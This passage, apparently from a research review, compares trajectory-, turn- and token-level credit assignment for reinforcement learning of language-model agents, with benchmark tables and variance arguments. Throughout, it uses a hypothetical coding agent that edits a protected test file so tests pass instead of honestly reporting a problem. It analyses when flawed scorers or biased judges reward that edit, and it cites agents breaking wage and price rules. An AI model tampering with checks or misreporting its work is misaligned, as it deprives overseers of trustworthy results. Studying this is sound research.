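PROVER, Jung and colleagues' method, needs fewer restarts because it tests only one short segment per group. It uses groups of eight episodes in which one to three succeeded. A separate language model, the *judge*, reads the shortest successful episode, searches the failed ones for a recurring mistake, and picks up to four consecutive turns from the successful episode that avoided it. PROVER then restores the states just before and just after those turns and runs eight continuations from each. If the success rate is higher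 from the later state, PROVER adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of every token in the segment.

Because the judge only selects which turns to test, a mistaken judgment mostly wastes samples. Suppose it selects the honest report at turn 80. The true change in value is $0.80 - 0.62 = +0.18$, but the standard error is 0.22 by Jung and colleagues' variance formula, so the report would get a bonus in about 70% of tests. If the judge selected a forbidden edit from an episode that succeeded by luck, the edit would get a bonus in about 2% of tests.

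However, PROVER ignores negative results, so a lucky edit that fails the test keeps its positive GRPO advantage even though the continuations show that it does harm. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this rule also biases the bonus upwards. A routine turn at a value of 0.62 would get an average bonus of about 0.10 by chance, compared with about 0.21 for the report.

PROVER is also limited late in training because it uses only groups with one to three successes. At an overall success rate of 62%, about 14% of groups qualify. Once the invented agent reports 99% of the time and succeeds in 79% of episodes, only about 1% qualify, so PROVER would rarely run while the agent still makes a few forbidden edits.

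The table shows average scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. Budget-matched GRPO runs more ordinary episodes to match PROVER's additional sampling.

| Model size | GRPO | Budget-matched GRPO | GiGPO | PROVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 54.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.4% |
| 4B | 60.1% | 59.8% | 59.9% | 64.4% |

Choosing the right segment to test was essential. When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge with a random choice of segment, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7%, no better than with GRPO. On search questions, 19.5% of the random segments received a bonus, compared with 62.5% of the judge's picks. A larger judge from the same model family did slightly worse than the default judge on all three tasks. The main results average three evaluation runs, so their reported spread may not show how much separate training runs would differ.

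PROVER generated 2.4% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld and 16.8% more on search questions, where each training step took 2.25 minutes, compared with 1.39 for GRPO. All three environments are simulated and easy to restore. A software repository connected to outside services would be harder to copy, and the judge would have to pick out a single turn, such as turn 80, from a hundred turns rather than from at most fifty.

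### Reweighting steps by their progress

Ding and colleagues' method, ProAS, starts from the trajectory-level advantage and changes how much of it each step receives, without estimating values. To do this, it compares the episode with a reference graph of known successful solutions. A step is *reasonable* if the graph contains it, and *advancing* if it also leads to a state that the episode has not visited before.

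In an episode with a positive advantage, ProAS sets the advantage of unreasonable steps to zero. In an episode with a negative advantage, it multiplies the penalty at step $t$ by $D_t/\bar D$, where $D_t$ counts the non-advancing steps from $t$ to the end and $\bar D$ is the average count. The idea is that an early mistake may have caused later ones.

This count can never rise during an episode, so a later step never gets a larger penalty than an earlier one. Suppose that in a failed 100-turn episode, the first 79 turns all make progress, and the agent then edits the test file and makes no further progress. The edit and each of the 79 turns before it get 1.11 times the ordinary penalty. If none of the 100 turns made progress, the edit would get only 0.42 times the ordinary penalty, while the first turn would get almost twice the ordinary penalty.

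Ding and colleagues tested the idea on one failed ALFWorld episode of 50 steps. At four points they kept the history so far, forbade the action the agent had originally taken, and sampled 50 continuations:

| Step | Non-advancing steps from there on | Success after forbidding the action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 24% |
| 28 | 23 | 16% |
| 40 | 11 | 10% |
| 47 | 4 | 0% |

The agent succeeded more often when Ding and colleagues intervened at a step with a higher count. But those steps also came earlier and left the agent more time to finish. The researchers acknowledge this difference in remaining time, as well as differences in the histories. The test also had no control in which the agent continued from the same point with the original action still allowed, so we cannot tell how much of the 24% came from forbidding the action and how much from giving the agent another 50 attempts.

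The training results support the treatment of successful episodes more strongly. The table shows success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3% | 57.0% |
| Redistributed penalties only | 71.6% | 63.8% |
| No credit for unreasonable steps only | 83.3% | 64.6% |
| Both (ProAS) | 87.0% | 64.6% |
| Both, with the number of remaining steps in place of $D_t$ | 81.5% | 63.0% |

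On ALFWorld, most of the gain comes from withholding credit from unreasonable steps, which made up 41.6% of the steps in successful GRPO episodes. ProAS improves GiGPO much less, raising its ALFWorld success rate from 90.1% to 91.9% with the same model.

ProAS also needs more information than the final reward. In the main experiments, Ding and colleagues built the initial reference graph from human or official annotations. When they built it from another model's successful episodes instead, ProAS still reached a success rate of 83.6% on ALFWorld. When they replaced the graph's labels with random ones, the success rate fell to 47.7%, far below GRPO's.

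The graph grows during training as ProAS adds the valid steps of each new successful episode. This helped on ALFWorld, where a fixed graph reached only 82.8%. But episodes count as successful based on the scorer's reward. If one forbidden edit received a reward of 1 by luck, the edit could enter the graph as a reasonable step, and later successful episodes would reinforce it.

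## What changes when individual turns get rewards of their own?

The methods described so far only divide up the outcome reward. GiGPO does this by regrouping existing episodes, and PROVER does it by sampling extra continuations. A *turn reward* is a separate score for one turn, and it can give the training algorithm information that the outcome reward lacks.

The difference matters most when the outcome reward is flawed. Under the flawed scorer described earlier, a forbidden edit at turn 80 succeeds with probability 0.8 and an honest report with probability 0.2, so even exact turn-level credit reinforces the edit. If a program compares the protected file with the original and subtracts 1 when the agent has changed it, the edit's expected return falls to −0.2 and the report becomes the better action. Without discounting, subtracting the 1 at turn 80 rather than at the end of the episode affects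 how noisy the credit is, but not which action is best.

Methods can therefore differ in two independent ways:

| | One advantage per episode | Separate advantages for turns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | GRPO | GiGPO, Turn-PPO |
| Outcome and turn rewards | GRPO with summed rewards | MT-GRPO, MT-PPO |

### What summing the rewards loses

The two methods in the bottom right come from Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*. They note that several earlier methods gave tool-using agents turn rewards but added them to the outcome reward before computing a single advantage, so the sum no longer showed how much each turn had earned.

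Suppose an agent searches once and then answers. It earns a reward of 1 if the search finds the answer and another 1 if its final answer is correct. The table shows a group of four episodes, one for each combination of outcomes. The last two columns use MT-GRPO, explained below, with both kinds of reward weighted equally.

| Search | Answer | Sum | GRPO on the sum, both turns | MT-GRPO, search turn | MT-GRPO, answer turn |
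|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct | 2 | +1.41 | +2 | +1 |
| Good | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Bad | Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Bad | Wrong | 0 | −1.41 | −2 | −1 |

In the two middle episodes, GRPO provides no learning signal for either turn, although one agent answered correctly and the other did not. MT-GRPO reinforces the correct answer and penalizes the wrong one.

In this example, summing the rewards adds noise but no bias. The search reward is already fixed when the agent writes its answer, so at the answer turn it acts like a baseline that does not depend on the action, and its effect averages to zero. Including it doubles the variance of the answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation. In a longer episode, each turn's advantage would contain noise from the rewards of all earlier turns.

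### Comparing summed and separate rewards

The first version of the paper, from May 2025, tests this two-turn case. A 7-billion-parameter model could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer a trivia question. Programs computed all the rewards. The first turn earned 0.2 if the search ran without an error and 0.5 if the results contained an accepted answer. The outcome reward gave 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the response contained an accepted answer, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

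MT-GRPO applies GRPO's formula separately to the turn rewards and the outcome rewards of a group, giving $\hat A_i^T$ and $\hat A_i^O$ for episode $i$. The advantages of the two turns are

$$\hat A_{i,1} = \hat A_i^T + \eta\,\hat A_i^O, \qquad \hat A_{i,2} = \hat A_i^O,$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the outcome in the search turn. The answer gets no credit for the search, but the search still gets credit for the answer it made possible.

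The table converts the average rewards on validation questions into rates.

| Training | Search ran correctly | Results contained the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 4.7% |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, summed rewards | 100% | 74% | 33.5% |
| MT-GRPO | 100% | 79% | 50.1% |

Only the agent trained on the outcome reward alone failed to call tools, although the abstract attributes this failure to the baselines as a group. This agent also lost most of its formatting score, so its training probably collapsed. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how much the turn rewards help in a stable run.

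The gap between the last two rows is more informative because both methods used the same rewards. MT-GRPO raised exact matches by almost 17 points, but the share of useful searches by only four. Most of the improvement was therefore in the answers, which fits the idea that search rewards had added noise to the answer turn. But MT-GRPO also puts both kinds of reward on the same scale before combining them, whereas in the sum a reward's influence depends on its size. Applying $\hat A_i^T + \eta\,\hat A_i^O$ to both turns would separate the effect of assigning rewards to particular turns from the effect of rescaling them, but Zeng and colleagues did not include this control.

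### Turn rewards with a critic

A later version of the paper, under a new title, adds MT-PPO, which places each turn's reward at the end of that turn and trains a critic. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the sum of the remaining rewards minus the critic's prediction of that sum.

When rewards are given should matter less with a good critic. If all rewards arrive at the end, a reward for an early search still counts towards the advantages of later turns. But an exact critic would predict that reward from the search results and subtract it. A learned critic does this imperfectly, and without the reference answer, it can't reliably determine whether a search succeeded.

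On Sokoban, agents solved the following shares of puzzles after 300 training steps:

| Rewards | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Outcome and turn rewards, merged | 25.8% | 50.8% |
| Outcome and turn rewards, separate | Not reported | 65.6% (MT-PPO) |

Adding turn rewards improved PPO by 12.5 points, and placing each reward at its own turn improved it by another 14.8. All five rates are multiples of 1/128, so the test probably used 128 puzzles. In that case, the 14.8-point gain would have a standard error of about six points from sampling, without counting variation between training runs.

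The comparison on search questions is less useful for isolating the effect of reward placement, because Zeng and colleagues took the test scores for merged rewards from an earlier paper with its own reward design. For MT-PPO, they used a language-model judge that was given the reference answer and scored every turn. A search turn got +0.1 if it was correctly formatted or −0.2 if it wasn't, and +0.3 if it found useful information. The judge then subtracted 0.1 for every search so far, including the current one. A useful, well-formatted search therefore earned +0.3 if it was the agent's first, +0.2 if it was the second and nothing if it was the fourth.

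### A turn-level advantage that did worse

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to generate tasks, simulate the user and tools, and evaluate the agent's episodes. Each time this model produced a user message or tool result, it also scored the agent's turn as 1, 0 or −1.

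By default, their method ignores these scores and applies GRPO to a final reward. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter agent, Tang and colleagues replaced this advantage with one that came directly from the turn score $r_t$:

$$\hat A_t = \begin{cases}(r_t+1)/2 & \text{if } r_t \ge 0\\ (r_t-1)/2 & \text{if } r_t < 0.\end{cases}$$

Scores of 1, 0 and −1 become advantages of +1, +0.5 and −1. Before training, the agent scored 32.1 on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. It scored 33.0 after training with these advantages and 35.6 after training with GRPO's. The 95% confidence interval for GRPO's result runs from 32.4 to 39.0, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Each method scored higher on one of the two sets of single-turn tasks, by less than a point.

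Tang and colleagues call their formula naive and point out that its advantages do not necessarily average to zero. For example, the judge is instructed to score a tool call 0 if it is valid but redundant or slightly off-purpose, and the formula gives that call an advantage of +0.5. Training then makes the call more probable each time the agent samples it, and its probability falls only because better calls are reinforced more strongly.

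Leaving the average advantage in can add a lot of noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose the agent picks a call with an advantage of 1 with probability 0.6, and a call with an advantage of 0.5 with probability 0.4. If the only parameter is the log-odds of the better call, the expected gradient is 0.12 whether or not we subtract the average advantage of 0.8. But subtracting it reduces the variance from 0.118 to 0.0024, a factor of 49.

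The formula also drops the final reward and gives a turn no credit for anything that happens later, which centering would not fix. A search that looks unpromising but leads to the solution would get only its own low score. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' GRPO experiment, which compares two uses of the same rewards, this experiment therefore compares two different reward signals. It is evidence against relying on a judge's immediate score for each turn, but not against turn-level credit in general.

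### When turn rewards change the goal

An agent can sometimes collect turn rewards without finishing its task. Under MT-PPO's scoring rules, three useful searches followed by a wrong answer earn 0.6 in turn rewards, twice as much as one useful search. Without the penalty for repeated searches, every further useful search would add 0.4. When Zeng and colleagues removed the penalty, the number of turns became excessive or erratic and training suffered. Tripling the penalty also lowered accuracy, perhaps because even a useful second search then reduced the agent's total turn reward by 0.2.

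Scores that are never negative create a similar incentive. *PAIR* (2026) includes a baseline in which GPT-4o-mini rates each turn from 1 to 10, and the code rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1. If a developer added such scores to an outcome reward of 1, twenty unnecessary turns rated 0.5 each would earn ten times as much as finishing the task.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe older versions of this problem. A simulated cyclist rewarded for staying balanced may ride in circles if turning towards its destination risks a fall. A football robot rewarded for reaching the ball may touch it repeatedly instead of scoring.

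Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that avoids this. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the state, called a *potential*. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards an agent collects between leaving a state and returning to it sum to zero. Over a whole episode, they add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. If the potential is zero at every ending, this total is the same for all episodes of a task. From any state $s$, the extra rewards lower the expected return by $\Phi(s)$ whichever action the agent takes, so $Q$ and $V$ fall equally and the true advantages do not change.

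Suppose the coding agent receives a bonus of 0.7 when all tests pass. Under the original scorer, this raises the expected return of the forbidden edit from 0.2 to 0.9, above the 0.8 for an honest report. If the bonus comes from a potential, the agent loses the 0.7 when the episode ends, and the edit's expected return is again 0.2.

Potential-based rewards can make learning faster without changing the goal. If $\Phi$ is the critic's value estimate, the environment's reward plus $F$ is the prediction error that GAE uses. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that some learners make the same updates if they start with action values based on the potential instead of receiving the extra rewards. With GRPO, however, summing the extra rewards into the episode score has no effect when $\gamma = 1$, because their total is the same for every episode in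 the group and subtracting the group mean removes it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, any added reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal, except one that only rescales the original reward. The penalty for changing the protected file is deliberately not potential-based. It is meant to correct a bad objective by changing which policy is optimal, and a potential-based reward can't do that.

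The guarantee also depends on how the training method uses the rewards. Tang and colleagues' formula would credit the edit with its bonus but not with the later repayment. MT-GRPO has a different problem because it scales turn rewards separately from outcome rewards. Suppose a developer extended its first-turn formula to turn 80 and gave a turn reward of only 0.01 for passing tests. The invented agent edits the file in 30% of episodes, so dividing by the standard deviation would give the edit a turn-reward advantage of +1.53 and the report −0.65, the same values as for a bonus of 1. The average outcome advantages are −0.87 for the edit and +0.37 for the report. With $\eta = 1$, the total advantages are +0.66 for the edit and −0.28 for the report, so a bonus of 0.01 would be enough to teach the agent to edit the file, whereas adding 0.01 to the episode score would have little effect.

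### Errors made by turn-level judges

A program can check whether a search result contains an answer, but many other turns would need a language model as judge. The judge in *PAIR*'s baseline reads the episode only up to the turn it rates. Its score is therefore partly a forecast, like a critic's prediction, but training does not correct the judge when the forecast is wrong.

Random errors in turn-level rewards can cancel out the benefit of more frequent rewards. Suppose a judge scores every turn with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the advantage at turn 80 includes the errors from that turn and the 20 after it, whose sum has a standard deviation of about 0.9. The final reward after an honest report has a standard deviation of only 0.4.

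Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they do not average out. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that the judge errors that reinforcement learning passed on to the trained model were structured false negatives, meaning good responses of a recognizable kind that the judge tends to reject. A difference of degree in the judge's scores could become a fixed rule in the trained model. If the same happens with turn rewards, a judge that slightly underrates turns in which the agent stops to report a problem could teach the agent never to report one.

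*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) tested how well models judge whole episodes and found biases that would be harmful in turn rewards. When a task needed no tools, the judges often penalized direct answers and favoured agents that made unnecessary calls. They also tended to reward retries that could not work. The judges performed worse as episodes got longer.

Tang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter judge on 410 episodes, most of them constructed to be correct or incorrect. It approved 93% of the correct episodes, but 28% of the episodes it approved were wrong according to the reference labels. Some of these labels may be mistaken. The researchers inspected 20 episodes that a rule-based scorer had rejected and found that ten were correct. They tested only the judge's final rewards, not the turn scores used in the experiment that did worse.

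Two results give more direct evidence about training. *VAGEN*'s agents earned rewards from a judge with generic scene descriptions, and random step labels did harm in ProAS. Neither experiment varied the judge's error rate, so we do not know how accurate a turn-level judge must be for its rewards to help more than they harm.

Asking a judge several times can reduce some errors. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes ZeroGUI, which accepts an episode as successful only if repeated judgments are unanimous. If a judge wrongly approves 20% of bad turns and its errors are independent, requiring three unanimous votes would reduce this to 0.8%. It would also reduce the share of good turns approved, for example from 93% to 80%. But a judge that always mistakes passing tests for a proper fix would approve the forbidden edit all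 three times. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* likewise found that using a jury of judges does not remove the doubts they share.

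## How far do published comparisons settle which level is better?

Almost every method described so far beat GRPO or PPO in its own paper. Many of these papers train the same Qwen2.5 language models on the same two benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks) and WebShop (a simulated shop). Even so, ranking the methods by these scores is unreliable, because the scores for a single baseline can differ between papers by as much as the gain reported for a new method.

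### Scores on ALFWorld and WebShop

The table combines success rates from two papers. Peng and colleagues proposed HiPER, which estimates separate advantages for subgoals and actions. Chen and colleagues proposed VETTA, which adjusts a turn-level advantage token by token. R marks a score from the researchers' own runs, and C marks one they copied from the GiGPO paper.

| Method | Paper | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
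|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | HiPER | 71.1% (R) | 85.4% (R) | 56.8% (C) | 66.1% (C) |
| GRPO | VETTA | 72.8% (C) | 77.6% (C) | 56.8% (C) | 66.1% (C) |
| PPO | HiPER | 68.2% (R) | 82.8% (R) | 51.5% (C) | 68.7% (C) |
| GiGPO | HiPER | 86.7% (C) | 90.8% (C) | 67.4% (C) | 75.2% (C) |
| GiGPO | VETTA | 86.1% (C) | 90.2% (C) | 67.4% (C) | 75.2% (C) |
| Turn-PPO | VETTA | Below GiGPO (R) | 94.3% (R) | Below GiGPO (R) | Below GiGPO (R) |
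| VETTA | VETTA | 91.9% (R) | 95.5% (R) | 73.8% (R) | 76.0% (R) |
| HiPER | HiPER | 95.3% (R) | 97.4% (R) | 71.4% (R) | 83.3% (R) |

HiPER has the highest score in three of the four columns, but neither paper tested the other's method. The two papers also copied slightly different scores for GiGPO. Yao and colleagues, who proposed GRAFT, list the same ALFWorld scores as Peng and colleagues, but their WebShop scores are 2.4 points lower for both model sizes. The GiGPO paper probably reports two versions of the method, and Peng and colleagues seem to have taken the better score on each benchmark. If so, their choice makes HiPER's lead over GiGPO look smaller.

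Agents can apparently learn ALFWorld tasks with several dependent parts, such as finding two objects and putting both in the right place, without explicit subgoals. Peng and colleagues emphasize HiPER's large gains on these tasks and regard them as evidence for explicit subgoals. But VETTA, which has no subgoals, succeeded on 95.8% of the two-object tasks with the smaller model and 100% with the larger one, compared with 91.3% and 95.5% for HiPER.

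### How far the baselines move

With the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GRPO scores 77.6% in the GiGPO paper and 85.4% in Peng and colleagues' rerun. Ding and colleagues, who proposed ProAS, got 80.7% with a model of the same size. If the first two scores each average three independent training runs, their reported spreads imply a standard error of about three points for the difference. The 7.8-point difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

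That shift is larger than the 6.6- and 5.3-point gains over GiGPO that HiPER and VETTA report in the same column. GiGPO's own score of 90.8% is 13.2 points above the copied GRPO score but only 5.4 points above the rerun. We can't tell which gap is right, because Peng and colleagues reran GRPO, but not GiGPO, with the ordinary prompt. The set-up that helped GRPO might have helped GiGPO too.

The copied and rerun PPO scores differ even more within individual task categories. With the smaller model, the rerun scores were 9 to 25 points higher than the copied ones for picking up, cleaning, heating and cooling objects. With the larger model, the score on cooling tasks was lower in the rerun, at 52.5% compared with 80.3% in the copied figures. Each category contains few test tasks, so a claim that a method helps with one kind of task needs more evidence than a claim about its overall score.

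Some leads amount to only a few test tasks. VETTA leads Turn-PPO by 1.2 points on ALFWorld, which is fewer than two of the 140 test tasks, and it leads GiGPO by 0.8 points on WebShop, which is four of 500. The gap of more than 20 points between GRPO and HiPER with the smaller model on ALFWorld is far too large for a shifting baseline to explain, but better credit assignment is only one of several possible causes.

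### When the reward changes the ranking

Chen and colleagues trained every method themselves for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, which avoids the problem of copied scores. The Sokoban agents were 3-billion-parameter vision-language models, and the ScienceWorld agents were 7-billion-parameter text models. PPO\* is the token-level version of PPO that runs GAE across all the responses in an episode.

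| Method | Sokoban, sparse reward | Sokoban, dense reward | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO\* | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

GiGPO beats GRPO by 35 points with the sparse reward but loses by 13 with the dense reward, so anyone who saw only one result would have picked the wrong winner for the other.

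The dense reward gives the agent little more information than the sparse reward. The sparse reward gives 10 for solving the puzzle. The dense reward also subtracts 0.1 per step, adds 1 when a box enters a target and subtracts 1 when a box leaves one. But each board has only one box, so pushing it onto the target solves the puzzle, and the agent receives the extra 1 at the same time as the 10. Until then, the dense reward adds only the same 0.1 penalty at every step.

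The step cost does affect GRPO when all eight episodes in a group succeed, because shorter solutions then get positive advantages and longer ones get negative advantages. This does not obviously explain why the step cost would double GRPO's success rate while lowering GiGPO's. The reversal may instead reflect differences between individual training runs. Chen and colleagues trained one model for each combination of method and reward. Their reported spreads, at most four points, come from testing the same model three times.

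The results for turn-level critics are more consistent. Turn-PPO beats PPO\* by 43 and 49 points on Sokoban and by 10 points on ScienceWorld. The ScienceWorld test has 1,819 tasks, so the 10-point lead has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling error alone. Li and colleagues also found that Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO on Sokoban.

Turn-PPO applies both value estimation and clipping to whole responses, and it omits PPO\*'s extra limit on updates from negative advantages. VETTA keeps PPO\*'s clipping and this limit, yet it scored 84.9% on Sokoban, compared with 35.4% for PPO\*, so clipping is probably not the main reason for the difference. But VETTA also uses a smaller critic and different discounting, so the comparison doesn't prove that the turn-level advantage is responsible.

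### What else differs between the methods

HiPER's lead on ALFWorld depends partly on its prompt and on its penalty for keeping the same subgoal. The critic-based methods also train on more varied tasks than GRPO and GiGPO. Both papers' own runs use 128 episodes per update for 150 updates, but GRPO and GiGPO make eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, while the critic-based methods make one attempt at each of 128. A critic may therefore help partly by removing the need for repeated attempts, which leaves room for more tasks. That advantage would be real, but it wouldn't depend on whether credit goes to turns or tokens. Training the critic-based methods on 16 tasks with eight attempts each would separate the two effects.

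Methods trained on the same number of episodes may also use different amounts of computation. If GRPO avoided the computation for the full-depth critic in Chen and colleagues' tests and everything else stayed the same, it could make roughly 34% to 38% more updates in the same time. VETTA's two-layer critic takes only about 4% of each training step, so the difference is much smaller for VETTA.

Extra updates would probably not close every gap. With the larger model, HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 steps, while GRPO and PPO took about 140. Even if GRPO's steps were a third faster, GRPO would still take about twice as long as HiPER to reach 80%. Jung and colleagues, who proposed PROVER, found that running more episodes to match PROVER's budget did not raise GRPO's average score.

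The papers also report different kinds of uncertainty. Peng and colleagues average both their scores and their training curves over three random seeds, so the seeds are apparently separate training runs. On WebShop with the smaller model, HiPER scored 71.4% with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, and the copied GiGPO score is 67.4% with a standard deviation of 4.5. The four-point lead has a standard error of about six points, so it could easily be chance. With the larger model, HiPER leads by 8.1 points, with a standard error of only about two. VETTA's standard deviations are mostly smaller, but they come from retesting one trained model.

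Tuning makes VETTA's results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$, the weight of VETTA's token-level credit, to 1 on ALFWorld and Sokoban, 3 on WebShop and 0.25 on ScienceWorld. With the smaller model, none of the three values they compared beats the copied GiGPO scores on both ALFWorld and WebShop, so VETTA's lead on both depends on choosing $\alpha$ separately for each. If they chose $\alpha$ using the test tasks, the reported scores are also somewhat too high. A developer with a new task would need several training runs to find a good value.

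### How often papers control for these differences

Zhang's survey of credit assignment includes an audit of how 42 papers on new methods reported their experiments. The 42 include the papers on GiGPO and Turn-PPO, but not those on HiPER and VETTA.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A matched comparison at the level of whole episodes | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit-assignment method | 39 |
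| Full parity of model, data and budget | 19 |
| Partial parity | 21 |
| A numerical estimate of the method's extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training | 10 |
| Results from repeated evaluation only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most of the papers test whether their own component helps in their own set-up, but fewer than half keep the model, data and budget exactly the same across the methods they compare. Repeated training is rare, reported by one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents or multi-agent systems.

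Zhang did not choose the 42 papers at random, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. The audit also measures what papers report, not whether their methods work. An improvement found by training each model once may be real, but readers cannot tell how much of it would recur in a second run. Zhang decided that the experiments differ too much for a valid ranking and removed a list of reported gains that was in an earlier version of the survey.

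### Short benchmarks and long episodes

Episodes in these environments end before turn 80, when the invented coding agent makes its decision. Chen and colleagues cap episodes at 50 turns on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and at 15 on WebShop and Sokoban. Successful episodes can be much shorter. The two ALFWorld examples that Peng and colleagues print in full took ten and seven turns.

The agents also work with less text. Peng and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, so a 50-turn episode contains at most 25,600 generated tokens. Their prompts include only the agent's most recent actions and observations, and Chen and colleagues' ScienceWorld agents see only the last two steps. By contrast, when a coding agent reads its whole history, a mistake may depend on something it read a hundred turns earlier.

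According to Zhang, researchers have evaluated current credit-assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. An agent that makes 300 tool calls would run for six times the longest turn limit here and 20 times WebShop's limit.

The published rankings may not hold for longer episodes. Noise from other turns grows with length, which should hurt GRPO more than a method that credits turns separately. But a critic must then predict success from more varied and rarer situations, and the exact state matches that GiGPO needs become less likely. Zhang conjectures that finer credit assignment becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer, and notes that no paper has systematically compared it with using the same computation to run more episodes.

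SAO, which Hou and colleagues used to train GLM-5.2, shows that a token-level critic can be practical on episodes of up to 300 turns. The reported comparison between token-level and turn-level critics used only mathematics problems, so it does not establish that a turn-level critic would do worse on such long episodes.

### Where each level has done best

Trajectory-level credit has done best where finer estimates are unreliable. In *RAGEN*'s experiments, GRPO was steadier than PPO on Frozen Lake, where random moves may make values hard to predict. GRPO also beat GiGPO on Sokoban with the dense reward and in Jung and colleagues' WebShop test with a 4-billion-parameter model. These results show that noisy or biased turn-level estimates can be worse than none, but they don't show that sharing one advantage across an episode is better in principle.

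Turn-level critics have done best on Sokoban, on ScienceWorld and on the household and robot-arm tasks in *ERA*. The agent in these environments takes a sequence of physical actions, and a single bad move can be hard or impossible to undo. This fits the idea that the choice between actions matters more there than the wording of a response.

Token-level credit has done best where a single response contains several important choices. It beat turn-level GAE in Hou and colleagues' mathematics tests, and PPO\* beat Turn-PPO on WebShop, where the agent writes its own search queries. With the larger model, PPO\* reached 74.8%, close to GiGPO and VETTA. Mixtures of the two levels scored highest in the VETTA and HyGAE papers, but the results of both methods depend strongly on the mixing weight.

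These patterns come from comparisons that changed several things at once. Chen and colleagues' WebShop ablation is one of the closest to a controlled test because it keeps the clipping and the critic's size the same, but even there, which level does better depends on how they trained the critic.

A controlled comparison would use one model, one prompt, one set of tasks and one clipping rule, and would change only the level of the advantage. The same critic could be used at the trajectory, turn and token levels. The trajectory-level version would subtract the critic's prediction at the start of the episode from the final reward, while the turn-level and token-level versions would run GAE over turns and tokens. Researchers would have to tune $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ equally carefully for each version, since the same values have very different effects per turn and per token. They would also have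 to report computing time and repeat the comparison at several episode lengths, such as 15, 50 and 200 turns.

Repeated training would take the most compute. In Peng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, the standard deviation between runs of GRPO and PPO ranged from about one to eight points. With a standard deviation of four points and six training runs per version, the difference between two versions' mean scores would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. Six runs would therefore be enough to detect a five-point gain, but not the one- or two-point leads that separate some of the best methods.

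## Does finer credit make an agent keep its values late in a long episode?

The benchmarks in those comparisons measure how often an agent completes its task, not whether it still follows its instructions at turn 80. A method that scores highest on ALFWorld could make the hypothetical coding agent more honest or less honest, depending on the reward.

### Four versions of the turn-80 choice

The table varies the agent's current habit and the chance of success after each option. The last column is the expected gradient on the log-odds of reporting, so a positive number means training makes honest reports more likely.

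| Case | Success after a report | Success after an edit | Agent now reports | Advantage of a report | Advantage of an edit | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward detects the edit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 70% | +0.18 | −0.42 | +0.126 |
| The reward is indifferent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The odds are reversed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 70% | −0.18 | +0.42 | −0.126 |
| The reward detects the edit, but edits are rare | 0.8 | 0.2 | 99% | +0.006 | −0.594 | +0.006 |

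In the first case, finer credit speeds up learning. In the shared-parameter example, a perfect critic needed about one episode where GRPO needed 311.

If the reward is the same whether the agent is honest or makes the edit, turn 80 becomes a routine turn, and no estimator can train the agent to prefer honesty. The estimators still differ in how they affect the agent's existing habit. GRPO's random updates on routine turns add up to a random walk, which can move an honest agent towards editing. Exact turn-level advantages would leave the habit unchanged. A critic that overestimates the value of passing tests would be worse than GRPO, because its updates would steadily favour the edit.

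Reversing the odds changes the sign of the gradient but not its variance, so with a perfect critic the agent learns to make the forbidden edit as quickly as it learned honesty in the first case. With GRPO, the agent still learns to make the edit, but noise slows the learning.

Reversed odds are realistic wherever a rule conflicts with the agent's goal. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents in simulated economies. Violations were most common where the agent had to cut labour costs without going below a wage floor or raise revenue without exceeding a price ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.2 broke the rules in 40% and 75% of cases in these two scenarios, compared with 6% to 8% in the other three. The study only evaluated finished models, so it shows where the conflict arises but not how it affects training.

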